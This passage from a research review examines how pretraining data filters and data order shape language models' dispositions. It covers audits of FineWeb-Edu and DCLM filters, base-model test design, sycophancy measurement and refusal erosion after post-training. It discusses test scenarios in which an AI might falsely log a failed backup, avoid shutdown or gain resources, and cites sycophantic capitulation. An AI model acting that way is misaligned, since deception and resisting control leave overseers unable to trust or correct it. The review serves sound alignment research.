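None of these studies sorted pages by what they say about AI. Tice and colleagues' blocklist shows that the DataComp-LM corpus still has plenty of text about AI after filtering, but nobody can tell whether the filter raised or lowered its share without the same count on the unfiltered pages. The table gives the likely direction for six kinds of text. "Indirect" means that the perplexity results support the entry, and "inferred" means that the entry is based only on the filter's design or scattered examples.

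| Kind of text | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction about machines | Smaller share (inferred) | Smaller share (inferred) |
| Forum argument | Smaller share (indirect) | Fewer quarrels, more explanations (inferred) |
| News about AI | Unclear | Smaller share (inferred) |
| Toxic speech | Smaller share (indirect) | Smaller share (inferred) |
| Moral discussion | More articles (indirect), fewer personal dilemmas (inferred) | More advice, less dispute (inferred) |
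| Assistant-like dialogue | Unclear | Larger share (inferred) |

A filter that looks for school subjects would probably give a science-fiction story a low score. The rise in perplexity on books is only weak evidence for this, because the rise is modest and most books aren't about machines. The rewriting experiment suggests that an encyclopedic summary of *2001: A Space Odyssey* could pass where a chapter of the novel would fail. A model trained on the result would still learn that HAL kills the crew, but it would see fewer long passages in which a machine reasons and deceives in its own voice. That might matter for the alignment prior, since a base model asked to act as an AI has to produce such a voice. It is unclear whether losing such fiction helps or harms, because fiction also contains loyal and honest machines.

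The two filters probably treat forum arguments differently. FineWeb-Edu fits Reddit much worse than FineWeb does, while the DCLM filter was trained on posts from a Reddit forum, ExplainLikeImFive. But those posts are high-scoring explanations, so the DCLM filter could score a long post explaining why an AI might resist being switched off highly, and might not do the same for replies disputing it.

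News about AI probably scores poorly under the DCLM filter, if the examples from Seo and colleagues are typical. The effect of the FineWeb-Edu filter is harder to guess, because a report on a new chatbot might count as technology, politics or business, and the filter treats those subjects differently.

Perplexity rose by between 14 and 32 per cent on nine collections from the "manosphere", a set of online communities known for hostility to women. It also rose on 4chan and Gab, two sites with little moderation. But it rose by 25 per cent on ordinary Reddit posts too, so the filter may be discarding informal writing in general, hostile or not. Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu can't isolate how hostile text affects a model, because the two differ in far more than hostility.

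The filters' effect on moral discussion depends on its genre. FineWeb-Edu fits Wikipedia's articles on philosophy and religion better than FineWeb does, so a model trained on it has probably seen more accounts of what Kant thought about lying. A post by someone who covered up a mistake at work and wonders whether to confess is closer to what the backup question tests, but it resembles the Reddit text that FineWeb-Edu fits worse. The DCLM filter might keep a calm answer to that post, since advice resembles the assistant-style half of its positive examples.

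Neither filter is likely to select directly for a view of AI. "AI will deceive us" and "AI will not deceive us" share most of their words, so their fastText averages are nearly the same. The filtered text could still be slanted if people with one view tend to write explainers and people with the other tend to write stories or argue on forums.

### A filter that selects for assistants' answers

The positive set of the DCLM filter includes OpenHermes 2.5, which is synthetic, as Ma and colleagues note, so language models wrote its answers. Li and colleagues therefore selected web pages partly by how much they resemble the output of an AI assistant, before adding any instruction data or text meant to make a model safe. DCLM-Pool stops at the end of 2022, so few of the selected pages can be real conversations with ChatGPT. Most are presumably human writing in a similar style, such as tutorials,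 how-to guides and answers to questions.

Li and colleagues trained the DCLM-Baseline filter on assistants' answers. The filter ranks pages by how closely they resemble those answers, so it is safe to infer that DCLM-Baseline contains a larger share of assistant-like text than the pages it came from. It is unknown whether this larger share changes how a model behaves.

More polite, helpful explanation in the training data might make the helpful persona easier to call up, because a base model that continues the words "You are an AI assistant" has to draw on some kind of text, and such explanation is a natural match. But a tutorial shows little about character, since its writer answers the question and is seldom tempted to lie. The text may therefore teach a tone of voice without affecting whether the model reports a failed backup.

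Li and colleagues found that models trained on the filtered data still benefit from later fine-tuning on instructions. After such tuning, their main 7B model won 16.6 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model answers requests, against 10.4 per cent for Google's Gemma model. AlpacaEval rewards good answers, so this result does not answer the question about honesty.

DCLM's comparison of sets of positive examples could be reused to test whether the choice of examples affects how a model predicts an AI will act. One arm selects pages that resemble assistants' answers and another selects pages that resemble Wikipedia, with the same pool, strictness and recipe. DCLM scored the resulting models on capability tests. Retraining both arms at 1B-1x would take about 480 H100 hours, and the models could then be tested on a set of easy disposition items. The Wikipedia arm would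 score lower on capability, so the items would have to be simple enough for both models.

The filter's slant affects any study that uses DCLM-Baseline as its unmodified corpus. If a researcher adds stories about honest AI systems to one arm, the comparison is still fair because both arms share the slant. But the study measures the effect of adding those stories to a corpus already full of helpful explanation, and the effect might be larger or smaller on a less filtered corpus.

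### Auditing the filters directly

Counting pages would settle most of the inferred entries without training a single language model. Both filters work on text that researchers can obtain, and an audit could go as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of pages from the stage just before each quality filter. For FineWeb-Edu this is FineWeb itself. For DCLM-Baseline it is the pool after the heuristic rules and deduplication, because a sample of the raw pool would mix the effects of all the steps.
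2. Have a language model label every page without seeing its filter score. The labels should cover genre, whether the page discusses AI, how it portrays AI, and whether it contains moral argument or abuse. People should check a few hundred pages of each kind.
3. Score every page with both classifiers and record which pages pass.
4. For each kind of text k, divide its pass rate by the overall pass rate.

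In symbols, the last step gives

R(k) = P(pass | k) / P(pass).

If the DCLM filter passes 10 per cent of all pages but only 4 per cent of stories about machines, R is 0.4 (4/10) and the filter has cut those stories' share of the corpus by 60 per cent. Long pages can cause errors when only pages are counted, and the error was large for C4's word list. Counting tokens as well would guard against this.

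Rare kinds of page are hard to audit because a sample contains so few of them. If one page in a thousand is a story about machines, a sample of a million pages contains about 1,000 such stories. If 10 per cent of those pass the filter, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, which is good enough. If only one page in 100,000 is such a story, the sample contains about ten, too few to estimate the pass rate. The auditors would then have to search a larger sample by keyword, label what they find, and accept that they will miss stories that use none of the keywords.

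Pass rates alone won't show why a page failed. News about AI might fail because it is about AI or because it is news, and these explanations call for different remedies. Comparing it with news on other subjects would help, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewriting method offers a more direct test. The auditors could have a model rewrite each of a few thousand pages about AI as a news report, a story, a forum post, an encyclopedia entry and an assistant's answer, then score all five versions. If the scores vary with form but hardly with content, a researcher could get a story past the filter by rewriting it as an explainer, but this would remove the narrative form.

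The scoring would take very little compute. FineWeb-Edu scored 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 H100 hours. At that rate, a million pages of 1,000 tokens each would take under half an hour on one GPU, and fastText would need even less compute. Nearly all the expense would be in labelling, but Mendu and colleagues have already labelled a million pages from each of three corpora for harmful content.

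## What do the evaluation suites measure, and what do they miss about dispositions?

An audit of the filters would show which text reaches a model, but finding out how that text affects the model's behaviour requires testing the trained model.

### What DataComp-LM and FineWeb measure

Li and colleagues took their 53 tasks from LLM-Foundry, a public collection of tests that a base model can take without further training. Most prompts open with three to ten solved examples, which show the model the format, and end with an unsolved question. The results go into three scores:

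- MMLU is accuracy on 14,042 four-option questions from 57 subjects, after five solved examples.
- Core averages 22 tasks. They cover school science, everyday physics, trivia, reading, ambiguous pronouns and small puzzles such as closing open brackets. HellaSwag counts twice, once with solved examples and once without.
- Extended averages all 53 tasks. It adds mathematics, logic, medicine, more questions from admission tests, and MMLU itself.

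Core and Extended both use centred accuracy, so a model that gets 40 per cent right on a four-option test scores (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

On a capability test, a centred score below zero usually means noise or confusion about the format. Reading the score that way would be misleading on items like the backup question. If a model picks the honest log on 30 per cent of many such two-option items, its centred score is (0.30 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = −0.40, which reflects a clear preference for hiding the mistake.

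Only three of the 53 tasks concern how a model treats people. BBQ has about 55,000 questions on bias along nine social dimensions, and two versions of Winogender test for gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns. All three count towards Extended but not Core. If a new corpus lowered the score on each by 20 points, Extended would fall by only 60/53, or about 1.1 points, and gains on arithmetic tasks could easily offset that.

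Penedo and colleagues used eight tests to build FineWeb: CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SIQA, WinoGrande, ARC and MMLU. They wanted tests on which scores vary little between random samples of the same data, rise steadily during training, and are above chance for models of the size they trained. All eight are also in DataComp-LM's suite.

These criteria are sensible for a capability test, but a good disposition test could fail the last two. Honesty need not rise steadily as a model trains on more web text, and a model that chooses each of two actions half the time may not be guessing. A curator who applied the criteria strictly would discard tests that this research needs.

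Newer work also leaves out dispositions. Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, had language models write and refine instructions for cleaning 672 billion tokens of academic web text, then had another model carry them out. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 18 benchmarks. Models trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1, against 42.4 for DCLM's corpus and 36.5 for FineWeb-Edu. The benchmarks include all eight of FineWeb's and three on medicine, but none on safety or dispositions. Language models decided which passages to delete from the corpus, but nobody tested whether the deletions affected anything besides benchmark accuracy.

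### What DataComp-LM's authors report about safety

In an earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues listed fairness, multilinguality and safety as areas the suite did not yet cover. In the April 2025 revision, they still call these important areas for expansion, but they also point to a short appendix that compares a model trained on DCLM-Baseline with three other base models of similar size.

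| Test | What it measures | DCLM-Baseline | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Accuracy at spotting toxic comments | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Copyright | Reproduction of copyrighted text (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Share of toxic output (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| BBQ | Accuracy on questions where bias can affect the answer | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
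| Winogender | Avoidance of gender stereotypes | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Li and colleagues conclude that DCLM-Baseline has about as much bias and toxicity as the other models' training data. Their table can't support a conclusion about data, because the four models also differ in recipe and training compute, which DataComp-LM was designed to hold constant.

The tests also measure different things. CivilComments measures a capability, recognising abuse, and Copyright measures memorisation. BBQ and Winogender both concern bias, but they rank the models in nearly opposite orders, with Mistral best on BBQ and worst on Winogender. Either they measure different tendencies or at least one of them is noisy. RealToxicityPrompts comes closest to measuring a disposition, but the gap between 0.07 and 0.09 is small and reported without a margin of error.

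A better comparison may need no new training. DataComp-LM's standard evaluation already runs BBQ and Winogender on every model and saves a result for each task. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of models under fixed recipes, so comparing those scores across corpora would show whether the choice of text affects the two kinds of bias these tests measure.

### What is missing

Some tasks in DataComp-LM's suite have names or subjects that suggest they test character. The table lists each disposition the suite doesn't measure next to the closest task.

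| Missing disposition | Nearest task | What the task shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choice under temptation | Social Interaction QA | Whether the model has social common sense |
| Honesty | Misconceptions | Whether the model can tell popular errors from facts |
| Deference to oversight | None | – |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Enterprise PII | Whether the model can spot personal data in a text |
| Persona | Strange Stories | Whether the model can work out what a character thinks |

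A model could do well on all of these and still record the failed backup as normal. It would know that the log was false, that people disapprove of false logs, and what the owner would believe after reading it. A model needs the same knowledge to deceive someone well, so a higher score is not evidence of honesty.

The suites score base models, so they also miss how well behaviour persists after post-training. Even capabilities can change a lot at that stage. When Li and colleagues trained their 7B model on instructions, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 2.1 to 52.5 per cent, while its Core score fell from 56.0 to 55.0. They didn't go on to preference training, so their results are little guide to how a finished assistant behaves.

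### Why base models are hard to test

A base model has no settled character, so its answer to the backup question depends on the surrounding text. If nothing introduces the question, the model may continue the text as an exam, a thriller or a forum joke, and each would favour a different answer. Even if the prompt names a character, the answer depends on the wording used to do so. Post-training removes much of this variation by teaching the model to answer as one particular assistant.

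The order of the answer options can matter more than their content. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models had to say whether a person or an AI had written a text. On one set of short chats, the base model OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89 per cent of the texts with the options in one order and for none when the order was reversed.

A simple calculation shows how such a bias affects a disposition score. Let d be the model's real preference for the honest option, measured in log-odds, and b its bias towards whichever option comes first. The probability of the honest answer is σ(d + b) when that option comes first and σ(d − b) when it comes second, where σ is the curve from 0 to 1 used earlier for test items. With invented values of d = 0.5 and b = 3, the two probabilities are 97 and 8 per cent. Their average is 52 per cent, but without the bias the model would choose the honest option 62 per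 cent of the time. If the tester records only the likelier option in each order, the score is exactly 50 per cent.

Averaging scores over both orders removes the order bias but pulls every score towards one half, which can hide a real difference between two arms. Averaging the log-odds avoids this. For example, log-odds of 3.5 in one order and −2.5 in the other average to 0.5, the true preference. Tice and colleagues averaged over four wordings in both orders. Order bias could help explain a misalignment rate near 50 per cent, but not the 9 per cent they report for one model.

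Order effects aren't always this large. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), base models chose between a response that met a written requirement and one that didn't. Swapping the options changed accuracy by 0.6 points on average, but by 8.6 points for Qwen3-14B. The average understates the effect a little because positive and negative changes cancel. The effect may also be smaller because only one option met the requirement, which gives position less influence on the choice. Disposition items are meant to leave both options open, so order probably affects them more.

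Post-training doesn't remove the problem either. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that reversing the options shifted the value judgements of instruction-tuned models.

The scoring method is another source of error. LLM-Foundry compares the probabilities of the option letters, while Hugging Face's LightEval compares those of the full answer texts. Li and colleagues tried both on MMLU. Models with about a billion parameters scored around 25 per cent by letter, which is chance level, but above chance by full text. Scoring by letter was more informative for stronger models. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all scored between 43 and 44 per cent by full text, but between 56 and 62 per cent by letter.

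A small model may therefore show a disposition only under full-text scoring. That method also favours short answers and common phrases, so the two options in each item need similar lengths and equally common wording.

### Tests that work on small base models

Two-option scenarios like the backup question are the most direct test. The tester reads one probability per item, so running thousands of items takes little compute. Tice and colleagues wrote each misaligned option to be useful for many possible goals, for example by helping the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. The score shows which action the model predicts an AI assistant will take when tempted.

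Such scenarios also help the model by listing the honest action, which real situations seldom do, and their wording can reveal which option the author approves of. In one example that Tice and colleagues print, the bad option mentions misleading the evaluators, so a model could pass by recognising the approved answer. Comparisons between arms are less vulnerable because both arms get the same hints, but a corpus that makes a model better at recognising approved answers could still appear to improve its conduct.

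Personality inventories measure a wider range of dispositions. Tice and colleagues used TRAIT, a set of multiple-choice questions about the Big Five personality traits and three darker ones, such as narcissism. Each question has two answers that express a lot of the trait and two that express little, and the score is the share of high-trait answers the model chooses. An inventory can show whether the effects of a change in the data extend beyond the situations in the added text, for instance whether stories about loyal AI systems also make a model's answers more agreeable.

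The scores are fragile, though. *Style over Story* (2025) cites work by Shu and colleagues in which irrelevant changes to the prompt shifted self-reported personality scores. Describing one's own character also has no consequences, so conscientious answers on TRAIT are weaker evidence of honesty, in the sense of admitting an error, than a choice to report the failed backup.

Toxicity tests suit base models best because they need neither a persona nor answer options. The tester supplies the start of a text, lets the model continue it, and counts the toxic continuations. This count measures how readily the model produces hostile language, but it doesn't detect deception in polite language.

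Refusal is much harder to test at this stage. A base model given a harmful request may simply continue with another request, which is neither refusal nor compliance. The tester can compare the probability of a written refusal with that of a helpful reply, but this mostly shows whether the training text contained refusals in that format. Giving every arm the same brief post-training produces clearer answers, but the safety examples in that training may mask the effect of the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning mix of 2.15 million conversations included 150,000 safety examples.

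A more careful design comes from Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy is the tendency to give way to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages, 504 of them from pretraining, as follows:

1. The prompt describes an act, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether it was wrong or acceptable.
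2. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves. They run every item with both verdicts, so all checkpoints start from the same position.
3. The user replies with an opposing opinion, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" or a neutral remark.
4. The researchers read the probability of each verdict in the assistant's next answer.

For an opposing opinion, their measure of capitulation is

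P(verdict changes | opposing opinion) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark),

averaged over the two starting verdicts. The second term matters a great deal for base models. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46 per cent of the time after a neutral remark and 70 per cent after an opposing opinion. A test without the neutral remark would have reported 70 per cent capitulation, but pressure accounts for only 24 points of it.

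Huang and Cai also flag checkpoints that fail a set of questions with known answers, which separates checkpoints that can't follow the exchange from those willing to yield. Evaluators could apply both controls to the backup question by removing the temptation in one version and asking only what happened to the backup in another.

### Can dispositions drift unseen?

Curators try many versions of a corpus and keep the one with the best capability score. If the versions also teach different dispositions, curators are choosing among those too without knowing it, since nobody has measured them.

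How far selection moves a disposition depends on how closely the disposition tracks capability. Suppose that both scores follow a normal distribution across the candidate corpora, with correlation ρ. The corpus with the best capability score out of n then has an expected disposition score of

ρ × mₙ

standard deviations from the average, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten candidates mₙ is 1.54, so a correlation of 0.3 gives a shift of 0.46 standard deviations. If ρ is zero, selection causes no expected shift, but the winner's disposition is still a random draw and could lie far from the average. A curator who tests only capability can't tell these cases apart.

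DataComp-LM shows how choosing a filter by benchmark score can drop a safety criterion. One of the filters that Li and colleagues compared, AskLLM, has a language model judge each page, and they included freedom from harmful content among the criteria in its prompt. AskLLM scored lower on Core than fastText and took far more compute to run, so they chose fastText, which has no such criterion. This was reasonable for their purpose. Their toxicity appendix doesn't compare models trained on the two selections, so the harm from dropping the criterion, if any, is unknown.

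The argument also depends on corpora differing in the dispositions they teach. Tice and colleagues changed the rate of misaligned choices by 36 points on one set of questions, while average capability fell by at most 4 points. So capability scores can stay nearly level while a disposition changes a lot. But they used documents written to change that disposition, and an ordinary quality filter might change it much less.

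Huang and Cai report a case closer to ordinary practice. In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced data that included instructions. A capability suite would not have shown this rise. Instruction text is a plausible cause, but there was no control arm without it, and it evidently doesn't have the same effect in every model. Apertus 8B also had instruction-style text in its pretraining mix, yet its capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 until fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first published checkpoint and showed no trend afterwards.

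Nobody has shown that ordinary curation causes a large drift, and post-training might erase one. Huang and Cai's results partly support the second point. A base model's behaviour added little to predictions of which questions the released model would yield on under pressure, once its answers without pressure were taken into account. In six released models that shared a base with others, the base model's behaviour removed at most 15 per cent of the remaining prediction error, while the released model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85 to 98 per cent.

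Post-training seems to change which questions a model yields on more than how much it yields on average. Across 29 lineages, the median change in capitulation between the base and released model was 0.11, in either direction. This doesn't prove that a difference caused by pretraining data would survive post-training, because the lineages differ in many other ways, but it makes complete erasure a poor default assumption.

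The first point is weaker than it sounds, because few people have looked. DataComp-LM's appendix compares models with different recipes, and Mi and colleagues ran no disposition tests. The mechanism in the drift argument is plausible, but the size of its effect is currently unknown, and the reply rests mostly on the fact that nobody has measured it.

A first measurement could use existing models. Penedo and colleagues published all of the more than 70 models they trained while building FineWeb. They trained two on each version of the data, with different starting weights and random samples of text. A researcher could give every model the same 1,000 easy disposition items, along with questions that check comprehension. If disposition scores differ more between versions than within pairs, the choice of filter affects dispositions, and the correlation between disposition and capability scores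 estimates ρ.

With 1,000 items and rates near 50 per cent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 points, not counting variation between training runs. The study could therefore detect gaps of about five points, but not much smaller ones. The models have only 1.71 billion parameters, and many were trained on just 28 billion tokens, so some would probably fail the comprehension questions. It would be better to start with those trained on 350 billion tokens. Finding no difference would be evidence against drift among FineWeb's own candidate filters, which are mostly variations on the same rules, but would not show what happens with a filter as selective as DCLM's.

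## What do open models with a known data order add?

A finished model shows only the combined effect of all its training text. To find out when a behaviour appeared, or whether particular text caused it, researchers need copies of the model from earlier in training and a record of the text it was trained on between them. Some open model suites provide both. A researcher can then resume training from an earlier copy, change the text that follows, and use the original model as the control.

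### What a suite releases

For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, once on The Pile and once on a deduplicated copy of it. Each model processed 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, and models trained on the same corpus read the same batches in the same order. The team saved the weights at the start, at ten points in the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model. They also published the code, the tokenised text and a script that rebuilds every batch exactly.

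The script is useful because a document can be in the corpus without having been in the training run. The Pile comes to 334 billion tokens with this tokeniser, so the standard models were not trained on about a tenth of it.

Researchers can learn a good deal from a record of the data order without training any new models. Biderman and colleagues found that a sequence's position in training did not affect whether the model memorised it. They also found that, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the corpus only after 65,000 training steps.

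OLMo 2 1B has 37 published checkpoints from its first 76 billion tokens. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used them to trace when moral distinctions appear inside the model. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could distinguish pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" after about 1,000 pretraining steps. Pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them, took about 5,000. The study took six hours on a laptop. Its results show when the information becomes available to the model, but they are not evidence that the model acts on it.

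The table compares four suites. A dash means none of the works named in this section reports the detail, though the developer may still have released it.

| Suite | Parameters | Checkpoints | Corpus | Data order public | Optimiser states public | Post-training stages released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model | The Pile | Yes | – | No |
| LLM360 Amber | 7 billion | 360 | – | – | – | – |
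| OLMo 2 1B | 1 billion | 37 early ones, 24 per midtraining run | 4 trillion tokens, then 50 billion of midtraining | Yes | Yes, at the end of pretraining | Assistant model, data and code |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7 billion | At least 20 from pretraining | Dolma 3 | – | – | Yes, in several branches |

### Branching from a checkpoint

Biderman and colleagues gave an early example of changing the text partway through training. They resumed training from late checkpoints after changing most of the masculine pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones. One version covered the last 7 per cent of training, about 21 billion tokens, and another the last 21 per cent, about 63 billion. The retrained models scored lower than the originals on a benchmark of gender bias.

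Each arm needed only a fraction of a full training run, and the arms were identical up to the branch. The experiment was also an easy case, because the change affected very common words and the benchmark targeted the same kind of bias. The result shows that text late in training can shift a closely related score, but it is weak evidence about whether a few thousand essays could change how a model behaves in situations that encourage lying.

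A more recent study shows what such an experiment involves in practice. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, wanted to know how much a model changes when it reads a document once. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B with some of the text replaced:

1. They loaded the released checkpoint from the end of pretraining, including the state of the optimiser.
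2. They rebuilt the data order. The training code cuts the text into chunks of 4,096 tokens and shuffles them with a random-number generator. The Allen Institute had published the seed, 42, so the same generator gave the same order.
3. They replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunks with their own documents and left every other chunk in place. The new documents made up 0.135 per cent of the tokens.
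4. They checked the inserted chunks and a sample of the unchanged ones against the originals, before training and after it.
5. They trained with the published settings and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as the institute had done.
6. They compared each checkpoint with the institute's own from the same step.

The released run served as the control, so the researchers had to run midtraining only once.

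### What can break the match

Without the optimiser state, a restarted run departs from the original at the first step. Most language models train with a version of Adam, which changes each weight w by

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε).

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant. In OLMo 2, each step keeps 95 per cent of the old v and adds 5 per cent of the new squared gradient, so the old average's influence falls to 36 per cent after 20 steps and below 1 per cent after 100. If the averages start at zero, Adam's bias correction makes the first step move almost every weight by the full learning rate, however noisy its gradient. The averages soon recover, but the weights have already shifted slightly. Two arms restarted in the same way are still comparable with each other, but less so with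 the released model.

Hardware matters because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Spreading a batch over a different number of GPUs changes the order in which the machine adds the gradients, and tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps. Banaei and colleagues used 16 GPUs instead of the institute's 256, along with different implementations of attention and the loss function.

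Published settings don't always describe what the software does. The configuration file for OLMo 2 sets one small term in the loss to 10⁻⁵, but the version of the code that Banaei and colleagues used ignores this value and applies 10⁻⁴. The code also skips chunks with heavily repeated text, so two of the documents they inserted had no effect on training.

They dealt with the remaining mismatch by design. Before training, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which of the two to insert. For each document d they computed

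τ(d) = L_new(d) − L_released(d),

where L is the average log-probability that a model gives to each token of the document. The effect of reading a document is the average of τ(inserted) − τ(held out) over the pairs. Anything that moves both documents equally, such as a different GPU count, cancels out.

Neither model had read the held-out documents, but the new model predicted them better than the released one did, by 0.024 on average. The effect of reading a document once was 0.022, so without the held-out documents as a baseline, comparing the two models would have made that effect look about twice as large. The researchers can't fully separate the influence of similar inserted documents from that of different hardware and software. They think the data mattered more, because the largest shift was in scientific papers, which made up 90 per cent of the inserted text.

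This method doesn't carry over directly to tests of dispositions, because a model has only one rate of reporting failed backups and no held-out counterpart to compare it with. The safest control is a second run of the unmodified data on the same machines, but that gives up most of the saving from using a released baseline. The released baseline may sometimes match closely enough without a second run, as it did for the loss curves in *Train Once, Answer All*. Banaei and colleagues also compared two of the institute's midtraining runs, which had different data orders and used 256 and 64 GPUs. On text that neither run had trained on, the two differed by only 0.0001 on average. This suggests that GPU count and data order matter little for average predictions, but a model's choice between two actions could be more sensitive to them.

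### What one reading leaves behind

An effect of 0.022 means that training on a document raises the probability the model gives each token in that document by about 2 per cent. The effect grew in proportion to the number of times the document appeared in training, up to 32, the most the researchers tried.

The checkpoints show forgetting that can't be seen from the final model alone. At the end of midtraining, documents inserted early and those inserted late had about the same average effect, roughly 0.018. Documents from the first 4,000 steps had an average effect of 0.084 at the next checkpoint and kept 21 per cent of it to the end, while those inserted after step 20,000 started at 0.022 and kept 82 per cent. The learning rate falls steadily during this stage, so early documents move the model further, but more text follows to overwrite them.

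The balance depends on this schedule. It might also help explain why Biderman and colleagues found that position made no difference to memorisation, though they measured something else and used another schedule. In a data experiment, two interventions with equal effects at the end of training may therefore have had very different effects earlier, and more training could make their effects diverge.

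Banaei and colleagues then gave both models the institute's full post-training. About 89 per cent of the average effect survived, but it had partly shifted between documents. The effects on individual pairs before and after post-training correlated at only 0.32. Post-training evidently doesn't erase what a model learned from a small amount of text, though this measures only how well the model predicts that text, not how it behaves.

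### Changing what a model reads last

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured behaviour instead. They took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B from 49 billion tokens into pretraining and trained each of six copies on another 500 million tokens, using a different kind of text for each. One of the two main arms used ordinary educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, and the other used safety text made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then received identical post-training.

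The researchers trained the control, the web arm, themselves, so they didn't need to match a released model. They used the suite for its early checkpoint, which let them skip training on the first 49 billion tokens.

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The pairs came from a general collection about helpfulness, and models often refuse less after such training. The researchers measured this loss as

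erosion = refusal rate after fine-tuning − refusal rate after DPO.

After fine-tuning, the web arm refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests and the safety arm 88.2 per cent. Their refusal rates diverged after DPO. The table gives the erosion in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. It excludes test prompts that also appeared in the sources of the safety text.

| Test | Web text last | Safety text last | Difference |
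|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

After fine-tuning, the web arm tested as safe as the safety arm or slightly safer, but the two responded differently to further training. The difference also appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both arms learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web arm and 6.1 points in the safety arm.

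Data order had a large effect in another comparison, in which two arms were trained on the same safety text and the same sample of DCLM-Baseline, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 21 points in the arm trained on the safety text last and 36 points in the arm trained on it first. An entry to DataComp-LM could not have tested this because the benchmark requires shuffling.

The result should be read cautiously because the researchers ran each 500-million-token window only once per arm. The three seeds cover only post-training and evaluation, so the researchers can't say how much a second run of the window would differ. Two other results partly ease this concern. The researchers found similar erosion when they rebuilt the safety arm with a single pass over its text, and the safety arm also lost less refusal than the web arm when they repeated the main comparison on Pythia-1B (10.5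 points against 25.3).

The content may not have to be about safety. Synthetic educational text also gave some protection, and after DPO that arm's refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety arm's. Prose about how AI models ought to behave gave no consistent protection.

The safety arm also more often refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' output was. On tests of persona and sycophancy, the ranking of the arms changed with the scoring method. Lu and colleagues conclude that the last window affects how well refusal survives later training, but they make no claim about the model's values in general.

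The effect also faded when the same window came later in training:

| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of them | Protection, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it could well be zero. If the effect depends on the share, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text at the end to get the full effect, which is four-fifths of OLMo 2 1B's midtraining stage. But the share may not fully explain the effect, because a 50-million-token window at the earliest checkpoint is also about 0.1 per cent and gave a clear effect.

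### Unsafe answers across the stages of OLMo 3

Researchers can also compare a developer's released checkpoints without training any models themselves. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared twelve versions of OLMo 3 7B in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. These are the base model, three stages of a standard assistant (Instruct), three stages of a model that reasons at length before it answers (Think), and five RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They gave each model 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each answer gave real help with the request.

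| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
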